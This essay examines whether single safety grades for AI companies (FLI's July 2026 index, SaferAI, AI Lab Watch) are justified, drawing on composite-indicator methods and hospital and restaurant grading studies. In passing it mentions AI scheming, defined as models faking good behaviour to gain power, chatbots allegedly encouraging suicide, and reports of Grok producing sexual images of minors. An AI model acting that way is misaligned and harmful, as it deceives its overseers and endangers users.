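# When a Single Overall Safety Score for AI Developers Is Justified

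## What is an overall AI safety score, and how are today's scores made?

An overall AI safety score is a single number or letter grade that summarises how well an AI developer handles the dangers of its technology. Those dangers range from harms already before the courts, such as chatbots allegedly encouraging users to kill themselves, to disasters that researchers fear but that have not yet happened, such as terrorists building a biological weapon with a model's help, or people losing control of AI. Several organisations score the companies behind the most capable systems. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the US-based nonprofit Future of Life Institute (FLI), is probably the best known, and gives each company a letter grade like those on an American school report. SaferAI, a research nonprofit that specialises in risk management, scores the safety policies that companies publish. AI Lab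 Watch, a website that one researcher maintained until September 2025, scored companies on what they were doing about extreme risks.

Without such scores, an outsider has a lot to read. Developers publish safety policies, research papers and model cards, which are technical reports that accompany new models. Journalists report accidents and lawsuits, and outside testers publish their own results. For *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, which covers only the safety policies, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) read more than 100 pages and wrote more than 100,000 words of reasons and suggestions. A score condenses all this material into something a journalist, an official or a customer can understand quickly.

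Statisticians have long produced overall scores for countries, which they call composite indicators, on subjects such as competitiveness, innovation or sustainability. They have learned what tends to go wrong, and much of that experience is in the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC). The handbook is about countries, but nearly all of it also applies to companies.

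### From indicators to a grade

An *indicator* is a single item that somebody grades: a model's result on a safety benchmark (a standard test), say, or whether a company has a policy that protects whistleblowers. Related indicators form a *domain*, such as risk assessment or governance, and the domain gets a grade of its own. A *weight* is the share of the overall score that one indicator or domain decides. The *aggregation rule* is the formula that turns the many grades into one. Most scores use a weighted average. A company with grades x₁, x₂, … xₙ, under weights w₁, w₂, … wₙ that add up to 1, then gets

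S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Weights are often nested, so a criterion's share of the overall score is its own weight multiplied by the weights of the categories above it. In SaferAI's criteria, as given in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), risk identification counts for 25% of the total. Within it, the classification of known risks counts for 40%, and within that, good coverage of the risks in the research literature counts for 50%. This last criterion therefore counts for 5% of a company's overall score. Anthropic got 50% on it and 10% on the other criterion in the classification category, which asks whether a company justifies the risks it leaves out. The two average to 30%, which adds 3 points to Anthropic's total. A perfect mark for covering the literature would have added another 2.5 points.

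*Coverage* is the share of a score's indicators, by weight, for which a company has usable evidence. If graders find nothing usable on indicators that carry 30% of the weight, coverage is 70%. The European Commission's *Your 10-Step Pocket Guide to Composite Indicators & Scoreboards* advises aiming for data on at least 65% of countries for each indicator and at least 65% of indicators for each country. This is a rule of thumb based on unweighted counts, but it gives a specific threshold for too little data.

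The OECD handbook divides making a score into ten steps. The first is to define what the score should measure, because "What is badly defined is likely to be badly measured". The definition should be based on what is worth measuring, not on the data available. For AI companies, the two are very different. One of the most important things a developer can do is stop thieves from copying its trained model, but companies rarely disclose what they spend on this, so FLI looks at how they assess cyber risks instead. Stein-Perlman, who wrote AI Lab Watch, had the same problem. A reader commented under *Introducing AI Lab Watch* that Google protects its assets better than OpenAI or Anthropic. Stein-Perlman shared that impression but could find no objective criteria, based on public information, that would capture it.

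The next step is to choose indicators. The OECD warns against mixing inputs and outputs without noticing. A country's research spending is an input and its new products are outputs, so an index of innovation *performance* should include only outputs, or relate outputs to inputs. Safety scores routinely mix the two, for example by counting both whether a developer tests for dangerous capabilities (an input) and whether its model refuses to help with a bomb (an output). This is harmless if the score is about responsible conduct, but harmful if readers take it as a measure of how much safety there is.

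The makers then decide how to handle missing values and use statistical analysis to check whether the indicators belong together. The second step is nearly impossible for AI companies because so few are graded. The OECD advises against such analysis when the sample is small compared with the number of indicators, and FLI grades nine companies on 37 indicators, while SaferAI grades twelve on 65 criteria.

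The makers then put everything on a common scale, assign weights and aggregate the results. No method makes the weights objective. The OECD says they "are essentially value judgements", and that includes equal weights. The aggregation rule matters as much as the weights, because an average lets a company make up for a bad score in one domain with a good score in another.

In the remaining steps, the makers should vary their choices to see how far the ranks move, break the total back down into its parts, compare it with other measures, and display the result in a way that does not mislead. AI scores are weakest on the comparison with other measures. An index of how well a country treats new businesses can be compared with the number of firms started there, but a score for avoiding catastrophe has no such outcome to check against.

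The OECD describes two camps of statisticians who disagree about combining indicators into an overall score. Aggregators think such a score can capture something real and gets attention from the press and politicians. Non-aggregators would publish only the separate indicators because they find the weighting arbitrary. Evidence can sometimes settle the matter for a particular index. The World Justice Project, which rates the rule of law in different countries, published no overall score until a JRC audit in 2012 found that one would capture 81% of the variation in its key factors. Countries that did well on one factor mostly did well on the rest, so an overall score would lose little information. The project has calculated one since 2014, according to a European Commission training course.

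### Practices, documents and models

People in this field apply the word "safe" to at least three different things, and a score can be sound for one and worthless for another.

A company's *practices* are what its people do, such as which tests they run before a release, who can stop a launch, and how they treat an employee who complains. Outsiders see these only in part. A company's *written framework* is its policy for identifying and containing catastrophic risks. Twelve companies have published one following the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Stelling and colleagues point out that California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and provides for fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own. A model's *behaviour* is what the system does when people use it, attack it or set it to work on its own.

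A company may do less or more for safety than it has committed to in writing. xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results but then, as Stelling and colleagues note, released Grok 4 without a model card. Alibaba Cloud has published no framework, yet its models did better on safety benchmarks than FLI's reviewers had expected.

Other scores measure only behaviour. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, December 2026) describes a tracker that compares how leading models behave as autonomous agents, which carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions. The gaps were large, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, did worst. Gray Swan and FAR.AI also test models rather than companies, while Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index grades how much developers disclose.

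The FLI index covers all three. Its Safety Frameworks domain assesses documents, four of its indicators are benchmarks of model behaviour, and most of the others concern a company's practices or what it has disclosed about them. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) sensibly tells business readers that the grades do not certify how safely any individual model performs and are better for comparing how vendors govern themselves than for ranking products.

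Not everyone reads them that way. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026), an article on the July 2026 results, opens by calling Anthropic the safest AI company in the world, citing expert evaluators who had given it a C+.

### What readers conclude from a score

According to the OECD, a composite indicator is justified by "its fitness for the intended purpose" and by acceptance among peers. Fitness for purpose is the more useful criterion, but the purpose should be the reader's, since people who quote a score seldom repeat the publisher's caveats. By this standard, any safety score is *justified for a use if the evidence supports the conclusion its readers will draw*, so the same score can be justified for one use and not for another.

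People mostly use these scores to compare companies, to judge whether a company is good enough, and to track change. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) includes all three uses within a few lines. It reports that Anthropic ranked first, that even it received "only a C+ overall", and that Meta rose from sixth place to fourth while xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

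*Ranking companies* depends less than other uses of a score on how harsh or lenient the scale is, and more on whether the grades are comparable. If every grade is half a letter too harsh, the order stays the same, but if the graders know far more about one company than another, the order may be wrong even when each grade fairly reflects the available evidence. Parts of a ranking can also be reliable when the rest is not. The economist Martin Ravallion wrote of the World Bank's Doing Business index, which ranked countries on how easy they made it to run a firm, that "Only top and bottom seem reliable", and the European Commission uses this remark in its training course. Someone choosing between Anthropic and Mistral may need much less precision than someone choosing between two companies in the middle of the table.

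*Judging whether a company is safe enough* requires a meaningful threshold and evidence about everything that could make the company fall short of it. Ranking first is not enough, because a company can be the best of nine and still perform poorly. An average is not much help either if the failure occurs in a domain where the company did badly.

*Tracking change* requires measuring the company the same way each time. If the indicators, the graders or the amount of disclosure change between two editions, the score can change even if the company hasn't. Constant errors matter less for this use, because a scale that always undervalues a practice can still show that a company has dropped it, provided the scale measures that practice at all.

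### The FLI index of July 2026

The July 2026 index is the fourth edition of a twice-yearly report. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) chose nine companies based on a public leaderboard of model capability, continued investment in the most advanced systems, and geography, since it wants at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. It kept DeepSeek for one more edition although the company had no model in the top ten at the time of selection. The company in last place is therefore last among nine that FLI considers important, and many smaller developers have no grade.

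The 37 indicators fall into six domains of unequal size:

- *Risk Assessment* (6 indicators) covers tests for dangerous capabilities, experiments on how far a model helps people to cause harm, outside testing before release, and rewards for people who report flaws.
- *Current Harms* (9) contains the four benchmark indicators, along with watermarking, user privacy, protection against users who strip out a model's safeguards by retraining it, the record of serious incidents, and military use. The last two are new in this edition.
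- *Safety Frameworks* (4) follows SaferAI's scheme: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the process.
- *Existential Safety* (4) looks at strategies for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, at monitoring of models inside the company, at technical safety research, and at support for outside researchers.
- *Governance & Accountability* (4) has one indicator on company structure and three on whistleblowing.
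- *Information Sharing* (10) ranges from publishing the standing instructions that a company gives its model to signing voluntary commitments, reporting incidents and lobbying on safety laws.

FLI's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026. Most of it was public, and the rest came from a 35-question survey that five of the nine companies answered. The staff sorted the evidence by company and indicator into grading sheets, which they sent to seven outside experts. The panel included the computer scientists Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Yi Zeng of Renmin University, Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, and Sneha Revanur, who founded the youth advocacy group Encode.

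The reviewers did not grade single indicators. Each read the evidence for a domain and gave every company one letter for the whole of it, against a description of what an A or a D requires and not against the other companies. There were no fixed weights within a domain, so a reviewer who thought outside testing mattered more than bug bounties could grade accordingly. Nor did every reviewer grade every domain; FLI assigned them by expertise. The letters then became numbers on the American grade-point scale, where A+ is 4.3, A is 4.0, A- is 3.7, B+ is 3.3 and so on down to 0 for an F. FLI averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, and then averaged the six domains with equal weight:

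overall score = (D₁ + D₂ + D₃ + D₄ + D₅ + D₆) / 6, where each D is the mean of the reviewers' grades for that domain.

These are the results:

| Company | Overall | Score | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
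| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The letter grades are less precise than they look. They are consistent with rounding each score down to the nearest grade boundary, so Anthropic, at 2.66, missed a B- by 0.04 points. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), in its December edition, gave OpenAI 2.31 and Google DeepMind 2.08. OpenAI has since lost 0.03 points and dropped from a C+ to a C, although one line of the July text still gives it a C+. Google DeepMind lost more than twice as much and kept its C. The numbers are therefore a better guide to change than the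 letters.

Even the numerical scores for December and July were produced in slightly different ways, because in between FLI added the indicators on incidents and military use, and one reviewer joined the panel. xAI's fall from 1.17 to 0.65 is probably too large for these changes to explain, especially since reviewers cited reports that Grok had produced sexual images of minors and the company skipped the survey for the first time. Anthropic's move from 2.67 to 2.66 is too small to interpret.

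The six domains have equal weights, so each counts for a sixth of the score, but indicators in different domains can count for different amounts. If a reviewer weighted all the indicators within a domain equally, each one in Information Sharing would count for about 1.7% of the total and each one in Existential Safety for about 4.2%. We don't know whether any reviewer did this, because reviewers weigh the indicators in their heads and FLI keeps individual grades confidential. For the same reasons, outsiders can't work out a company's coverage by weight or how much the reviewers disagreed.

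An expert who has read a company's file may grade it better than a fixed formula, which would have to set in advance how heavily to weight a bug bounty against an outside audit for companies as different as Google and DeepSeek. But two experts can read the same file and reward different things. FLI acknowledges this tension between expert discretion and consistency.

Mistral, in last place, made the more basic complaint to the news agency AFP that the framework does not suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral releases open models, and a company that does so is bound to score worse on some indicators, because it is hard to stop people from retraining a model they have on their own computers. But this affects only a few of the 37 indicators. An open developer can publish a safety framework or a whistleblowing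 policy as easily as a closed one, and Mistral has published neither.

### SaferAI's scores and AI Lab Watch

SaferAI takes nearly the opposite approach. Stelling and colleagues assessed only written frameworks, scoring all twelve companies on 65 criteria with published weights, for a total of 780 judgements. The criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and are grouped into four equally weighted dimensions: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. FLI uses the same four headings and some of the underlying evidence for its Safety Frameworks domain, but its own panel does the grading.

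Each criterion gets 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A score of 0% means the framework does not mention the matter, 50% means it covers it moderately well but leaves important gaps, and 100% means it could hardly be better. The steps are finer at the ends because the researchers thought it more important to distinguish silence from a passing mention than to make fine distinctions in the middle. Firm commitments score higher than discretionary ones, so "we will" scores higher than "we may consider". One researcher scored three of the dimensions, another scored governance, and two more checked the results for consistency. The researchers published the quotation and reasoning behind every score, so readers can find exactly where they disagree.

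The overall scores range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. OpenAI came second with 33%, and G42, an Abu Dhabi company, came third with 24%. SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework. To see how much of the shortfall came from an over-ambitious standard, the researchers added up the highest score that any company had reached on each criterion. A company that adopted the best existing provisions on every criterion would score 51%.

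Such a score is a good measure of how much a company has committed to in writing, and how that compares with its competitors. It doesn't measure whether the company keeps those commitments, or even whether they are any good: a framework can earn marks for defining a danger threshold even if the threshold is so high that no model would trigger it in time. A score also becomes outdated when the company changes its framework. Anthropic's 34%, for example, is for version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. Nor can the scores be compared with SaferAI's first ratings, which covered research papers and model cards as well as frameworks and, as *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* explains, used a scale out of 5.

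Zach Stein-Perlman produced AI Lab Watch alone. Its July 2025 version used public information to score seven companies in seven categories (AI Lab Watch, 2025). Risk assessment carried 27% of the weight, and preventing "scheming", meaning models that fake good behaviour to gain power, carried 21%. The other categories were boosting safety research (14%), preventing misuse (12%), preparing for extreme security (12%), sharing information about risks (8%) and planning (6%). Anthropic had the highest overall score, 27%, followed by Google DeepMind with 21%, OpenAI with 17%, Meta with 5%, xAI and Microsoft with 3% each, and DeepSeek with 1%.

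The weights were public, so anyone can break these totals down by category. About 21 of Anthropic's 27 points came from risk assessment and research. It scored only 3% on scheming and 3% on extreme security, which together made up a third of the weight. The total shows that Anthropic was ahead, but not that it had hardly begun on two of the categories its grader weighted most heavily.

Stein-Perlman wrote on the site that the scores and weights were largely judgement calls, and added, "I endorse the words more than the numbers". In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, which announced the redesigned site, he said he did not feel great about the numbers and saw the scorecard mostly as a collection of information. One reader asked why, in that case, it had so many numbers, and another asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% was supposed to mean.

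A percentage safety score is the share of points a company earns on a list of criteria, under weights the scorer chose, and it has no meaning apart from that list. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *AI Safety Policies* gave Meta 48% for its written policies, and SaferAI later gave Meta's framework 21%. The lower score doesn't show that Meta's policies got worse, because the two assessments used different criteria.

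Stein-Perlman replied to the first question that the numbers were much better than nothing, that they conveyed a lot of real information, and that he knew of no good way to make them less prominent without losing that information. One of the site's designers gave a more practical defense, saying that without the table visitors would face a huge amount of prose. The figures helped them decide where to start reading, usually wherever the companies differed most or a score was unusually high or low. The numbers need only be roughly right for this modest use. In September 2025 Stein-Perlman announced on the site that he was no longer maintaining it and might return to it or hand it over to someone else.

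## What does publishing one number achieve, and what harm can it do?

Few of the people whose decisions matter to AI companies will read 37 indicators for each of nine developers. A legislator's aide with an hour to prepare, or a reporter with 400 words to fill, will use a short summary or nothing. An overall score gives them that summary, which is the simplest argument for publishing it.

A score that is easy to repeat may also embarrass a company into doing better. The idea has a longer history in medicine. *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes* (Campanella, Vukovic and colleagues, 2016) describes three ways published ratings might improve hospitals. Patients may choose the better hospitals, so the others lose business. Doctors may learn where they fall short and want to improve for its own sake. Or a hospital may act to protect its reputation, an explanation researchers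 added after finding that the other two had fairly weak effects. Reputation probably matters most for AI companies too. Few people choose a chatbot by its safety grade, but a bad grade can reach a company's staff, investors and regulators.

FLI has some evidence of its own for this. Its chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the institute's survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions", and that more than half the companies had answered the latest one, after almost no interest at first. But Tegmark is judging his own project, and a company can fill in a survey without changing anything it does.

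Publishing a score twice a year should also make it harder for a company to abandon a safety practice quietly, but the July 2026 index gives this argument little support. Axios reported that FLI's reviewers had concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their systems approached specified danger thresholds. eWeek adds that some of the newer policies make action depend on what competitors do. Yet Anthropic's overall score barely moved, and Meta rose in the ranking. Readers learned about the changed commitments because the reviewers described them and journalists reported what they wrote. An average over six domains can easily hide a change in one, so a stable score is weak evidence that a company has kept its promises.

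### Objections to publishing a score

Readers may mistake a safety grade for a safety certificate. The usual answer is for the publisher to explain what the grade covers and for careful journalists to pass the explanation on, which works only if readers take it in. eWeek did pass it on, and told companies that buy AI to ask vendors for current test results, independent testing where it exists, incident-response procedures and an explanation of any major change in safety commitments. But Kim and Martin (2021) write in *What do consumers learn from regulator ratings?* that little is known about what people learn even from official ratings, which regulators publish in many industries.

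Companies may also work on whatever earns points and neglect the rest. The economist Phillip Leslie, who studied restaurant hygiene grades, raised this possibility in an article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005). He suggested that health maintenance organisations, a type of American health insurer, might respond to grading by adapting to whatever earned a good grade, whether or not the criteria suited them. Leslie also doubted that one rating would mean the same thing to everybody, since one customer wants the cheapest insurer and another wants the best care at any price. Users of AI scores differ at least as much. A school choosing a tutoring program needs quite different information from an official worried about biological weapons.

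Working for points is harmless, though, and even desirable, when the points are for something useful. If a company writes a whistleblowing policy only to improve its grade, its employees can still use the policy. The objection is much stronger for criteria that a company can meet on paper without changing its behavior.

Companies can also use their results in advertising, and the best of a weak group can present itself as the safest AI company in the world. FLI's scale gives some protection against this, because the reviewers grade against a fixed standard and an honest advertisement would have to mention the C+. A ranking gives no such protection, and anyone who repeats the rank without the grade makes a mediocre result look good.

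### The July 2026 grades in the press

Most journalists did mention the grade. An AFP report carried by NDTV opened with Anthropic's first place in the ranking but added in the same sentence that the industry was failing to deal with "existential" threats. Axios led with the weakened safety commitments and used the grades as supporting detail. eWeek began by reporting that none of the nine companies had earned better than a C+. The article that opened by calling Anthropic the safest AI company in the world would be much more useful to Anthropic's marketing department than any of these.

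Reporters also got details wrong. AFP's report put DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth, when it was the other way round, although a few paragraphs earlier it correctly placed DeepSeek just behind xAI, which was seventh. Axios wrote that the reviewers had graded 37 indicators, but they graded six domains. These errors are small, but they lend some support to the case for simplicity, because journalists on a deadline who sometimes put nine names in the wrong order are unlikely to report a table with 333 cells accurately.

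Axios also told its readers that the graders were an institute that has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic risk and a panel that includes several prominent researchers and advocates who share its concerns. People who see only the letter grade don't learn this.

Mistral explained to Axios in more detail why it thinks the index does not suit open models. It releases its models' weights, the trained numbers that make up a model, so the businesses that use a model decide how to retrain and deploy it and can add the safety controls they need. Mistral also argued that it is risky for a handful of companies to decide "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone, and that open models are a check on that power because outsiders can examine them.

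The point about customers is right, since a bank that runs a Mistral model behind its own filters learns little about its own exposure from Mistral's F. But the same freedom lets other people remove a model's safeguards, and the developer can't take the weights back once they are public.

Mistral's argument about scrutiny fits its record less well. A company that believes in outside scrutiny should do well on measures of disclosure, and Mistral doesn't. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) put Mistral in a bottom group of three that averaged 15 points out of 100, after Mistral's score fell 37 points in a year. IBM and AI21 Labs, whose main models are open, averaged 81, so an open developer can be transparent. Mistral also passed up the chance to describe its practices in FLI's survey, although Tegmark told AFP that the institute had reached out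 "many, many times".

People still disagree about whether releasing model weights makes the world safer or more dangerous. Anyone who makes a single score has to settle this for every reader through the choice of indicators. Separate domain grades would leave more of the judgement to the reader.

### Restaurant hygiene grades

Economists have tried to measure whether published grades change what businesses do, and the best-known study is about restaurants. In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of unsanitary kitchens. A month later the county voted to put hygiene grade cards in restaurant windows, starting in January 1998. Inspectors had been scoring restaurants for years, but the results weren't posted in the windows. A score of 90 or more earned an A, 80 to 89 a B, and 70 to 79 a C. For scores below 70, the card showed the score itself.

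In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie combined records of every restaurant inspection in the county from 1996 to 1998, the quarterly revenue of individual restaurants, and California hospital admissions for digestive illnesses, including food-related ones. Each city could choose when to require restaurants to display the cards, and inspections came at random times, so for much of 1998 some restaurants had cards and others didn't. The main sample was 13,544 restaurants.

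Average inspection scores rose from about 75 to about 90 over the three years, but most of the increase came from changes to the scoring criteria. In July 1997, before the cards existed, the county stopped letting inspectors deduct points for their overall impression of a restaurant, which added about 8 points. Another change to the criteria, in March 1998, added about 2. Jin and Leslie attribute an increase of 4.4 points, or 5.3%, to the cards where displaying them was compulsory, and a slightly smaller increase where it was voluntary.

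Customers noticed the cards. Before 1998, a restaurant's revenue did not change with its hygiene. When restaurants had to display their grades, revenue rose by 5.7% for those with an A and 0.7% for those with a B, and fell by 1% for those with a C. An A was worth nearly $15,000 a year to an average restaurant.

Higher scores could simply mean that inspectors had become more generous, so Jin and Leslie's most important finding was that the cards reduced hospital admissions for food-related illness by 20%. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have adopted restaurant grading since then. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials and commentators had cited the illness result in 61% of the debates it examined over whether to adopt grading.

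That result has not held up well. Ho and colleagues collected hospital data going back to 1983 and salmonella reports going back to 1964. They found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history, caused mainly by contaminated eggs, had hit Southern California shortly before the period that Jin and Leslie studied. The original hospital data began in 1995, just after the peak, so the outbreak's decline looked like an effect of the cards. In Orange County, which had no grading, the salmonella rate fell by 41% in 1998, compared with 20% in Los Angeles. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to the rest of Southern California, they found apparent effects of about the same size in counties that had not changed their grading.

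Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their conclusion in a reply with the same title, but agreed that the decline in Los Angeles was not significant when compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the cards may have improved hygiene in nearby counties too. Their critics answered in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* that the effect disappears when only two more years of earlier data are added, and that such spillovers would also undermine the original comparison.

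Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and revenue, or offer evidence against them. It seems that restaurants raised the scores on their cards and customers responded, but whether fewer people fell ill remains unproven. It took two decades and a mass of hospital records to learn this, and nobody has comparable records of disasters that AI companies have avoided.

Grades can also become less useful over time. According to the Transparency Policy Project, 58% of Los Angeles restaurants had an A when the scheme began and 83% had one by 2003. When that many restaurants have an A, it doesn't help customers choose between them. FLI's highest overall grade is a C+, so its grades won't have this problem for a while.

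The way a score is presented also matters. *Digitizing Disclosure* found that when the review site Yelp posted San Francisco's hygiene scores, people's intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to other restaurants. A warning shown only on the worst restaurants' pages cut those intentions by another 9%, and restaurants that got the warning were less likely to get a second one. For some purposes, clearly warning people about the worst performers may do more good than finely grading everyone else.

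### Surgeons' report cards

Publishing death rates may have done serious harm in heart surgery. New York State began publishing each hospital's death rate after coronary bypass operations in December 1990 and added individual surgeons in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, so that surgeons who took hard cases would not look incompetent. But a surgeon can see things about a patient that no database records, and can improve the published rate by turning away people who look riskier than their records suggest.

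*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2002) cites a survey in which 63% of heart surgeons said that, because of the report cards, they accepted only healthier patients for bypass operations. To measure the effect on patients, the researchers used records of elderly Americans from 1987 to 1994 to compare changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states. Earlier researchers had mostly followed people who had the operation, a group that surgeons select. Dranove and colleagues also followed everyone who came to hospital with a heart attack, a group the report cards could hardly affect because heart attacks are emergencies.

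After the report cards appeared, bypass patients in the two states became healthier relative to those elsewhere. Their hospital use in the year before surgery, a rough measure of how ill they were, fell by between 2.4% and 5.3%, while heart attack patients in general showed no such fall. Surgeons performed more bypass operations, but all the extra ones were on healthier patients, who got no measurable benefit. Sicker patients did worse. The share who returned to hospital with heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, on a base of 9.4%, and the share who had another heart attack rose by about 0.5 points, on a base of 5.5%.

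Meanwhile, the published figures improved. Among bypass patients, the death rate within a year fell by about one percentage point, which Dranove and colleagues attribute to surgeons operating on healthier people. Readers of the report cards would have seen steady progress while care for the sickest patients was getting worse. An AI score can mislead in the same way if a company can choose what goes into it, for example by deciding which of its models outsiders may test.

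The report cards also had a benefit, as teaching hospitals, which are probably better than others, took on more of the most severely ill patients. Dranove and colleagues measured only the first few years, and they note that hospitals might improve in the long run. They suggest reporting on everyone who has an illness instead of everyone who has an operation, which would leave doctors less room to choose their patients.

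Chen and Meinecke (2012) reached a different conclusion in *Do Healthcare Report Cards Cause Providers to Select Patients and Raise Quality*. They studied Pennsylvania from 1990 to 1992, when hospitals already had reason to prepare for the report cards but patients could not yet see them. Bypass deaths fell by only 0.05 percentage points, and they concluded that hospitals had neither selected patients nor improved. They and Dranove and colleagues, who date the effects in Pennsylvania from 1993, could both be right. Surgeons may have started to turn patients away only once the public could read the results.

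Campanella and colleagues reviewed 27 studies of public reporting in medicine and pooled ten of them. In the pooled studies, the risk of death was 15% lower with public reporting, but the results varied widely. About half of the 27 studies only compared the same hospitals before and after reporting, so any general progress in medicine would look like an effect of reporting. In Cleveland, for instance, one team found that deaths had fallen after publication, but no faster than in the rest of Ohio.

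Their review describes how Ontario first gave hospitals their bypass results in confidence and only later published them. Deaths fell by 29% between the period without reports and the confidential period, and did not fall further after publication. This suggests that hospitals can learn from a careful assessment even if the public never sees a score, though the confidential reports may already have led to the easy improvements.

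*Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, a recent review by Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues (2026), finds modest improvements in some outcomes, but also finds that surgeons avoid high-risk patients and become less willing to try new techniques.

### What happened to AI companies' transparency

The closest thing to a measurement of this kind for AI is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published three times. It gives developers up to 100 points for what they disclose about their foundation models, which are large general-purpose AI models. Disclosure is only one part of safety, but the index has a longer record than most scores of AI companies.

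| Edition | Companies | Average | Indicators | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | Original 100 | Information already public |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | Same 100 | Reports that companies submitted |
| 2025 | 13 | just over 40 | 100 revised indicators | Reports from seven companies, researchers' own searches for six |

According to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), all eight developers that took part in both editions improved, by 19 points on average, so the rise in 2024 was not due to better companies joining. Much of the increase came from the new reports, in which companies disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators. These new disclosures accounted for about half of the points scored by AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer.

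Wan and colleagues write that the new information mainly covered the people who prepare training data, the computing power companies use for training, and how companies enforce their rules for users. In *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), the average score had been only 17% on both labour and computing power, so companies did open up on subjects where they had been especially secretive. But some of the points were easy to earn, as several companies just clarified that they used no human labour to create their data.

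The companies wrote these reports because the researchers asked for them, so the project almost certainly caused some disclosure. It's less clear that publishing the number did. The researchers also spent months talking to employees about company practices, and this might have worked just as well without a league table, as confidential reports seem to have in Ontario. Or perhaps companies took the request seriously only because the first scores had embarrassed them. Nobody has run the index without publishing the scores, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

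The fall in 2025 is even harder to interpret because several things changed at once. The researchers revised the indicators, for example by adding questions about how companies acquire data and how people use their models. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI were added, and Microsoft, Stability AI and several others dropped out. Anthropic and Mistral submitted reports in 2024 but not in 2025, and companies that prepare their own reports score considerably higher.

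Wan and colleagues nevertheless conclude that transparency has deteriorated, and they have some good evidence. Meta lost 29 points and OpenAI lost 14. The researchers did not have to gather the evidence for either company, so missing reports can't explain the drops, though tougher indicators might. The best evidence comes from single items that a company used to disclose and no longer does. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Yet its overall score rose from 25 in 2023 to 66 in 2025, so someone who compared only those two totals would have thought the company was becoming steadily more open.

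The 2025 results also suggest that a ranking may put only limited pressure on companies. Five of the companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and all five finished in the middle of the table. Wan and colleagues suspect that major companies want to avoid an especially low rank but have little to gain from a high one. Even the prospect of a low rank doesn't motivate every company, since xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The index may have had more influence through lawmakers. Wan and colleagues report that the first edition contributed to the transparency requirements of the EU's AI Act, which apply to companies whether or not they care about their rank.

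## How uneven is the evidence across companies?

A company that discloses nothing deserves a low score on a transparency index, but its silence is harder to interpret in a safety score. It may never have run a particular test, or it may have run the test, got a good result and not published it. Anyone comparing companies on safety therefore needs to know how much the graders knew about each one. Outsiders can largely work this out for the July 2026 index, because the Future of Life Institute published the answers to its survey and the grading sheets that its reviewers read.

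### The survey

FLI emailed its survey on 20 April 2026. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered it, while Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. The previous edition also had five participants, according to *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025). Since then, Meta has joined and xAI has dropped out.

Companies that took part didn't have to answer every question. Almost half the questions are about whistleblowing, and Google DeepMind and Z.ai skipped nearly all of these by choosing "No changes since last year". Only Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI described their current policies in detail.

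A company's answer can be useful even when it is unflattering. Z.ai told FLI that it had commissioned no outside safety testing before releasing its model. FLI found no public mention of such testing for Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek or Mistral, so we don't know whether any took place.

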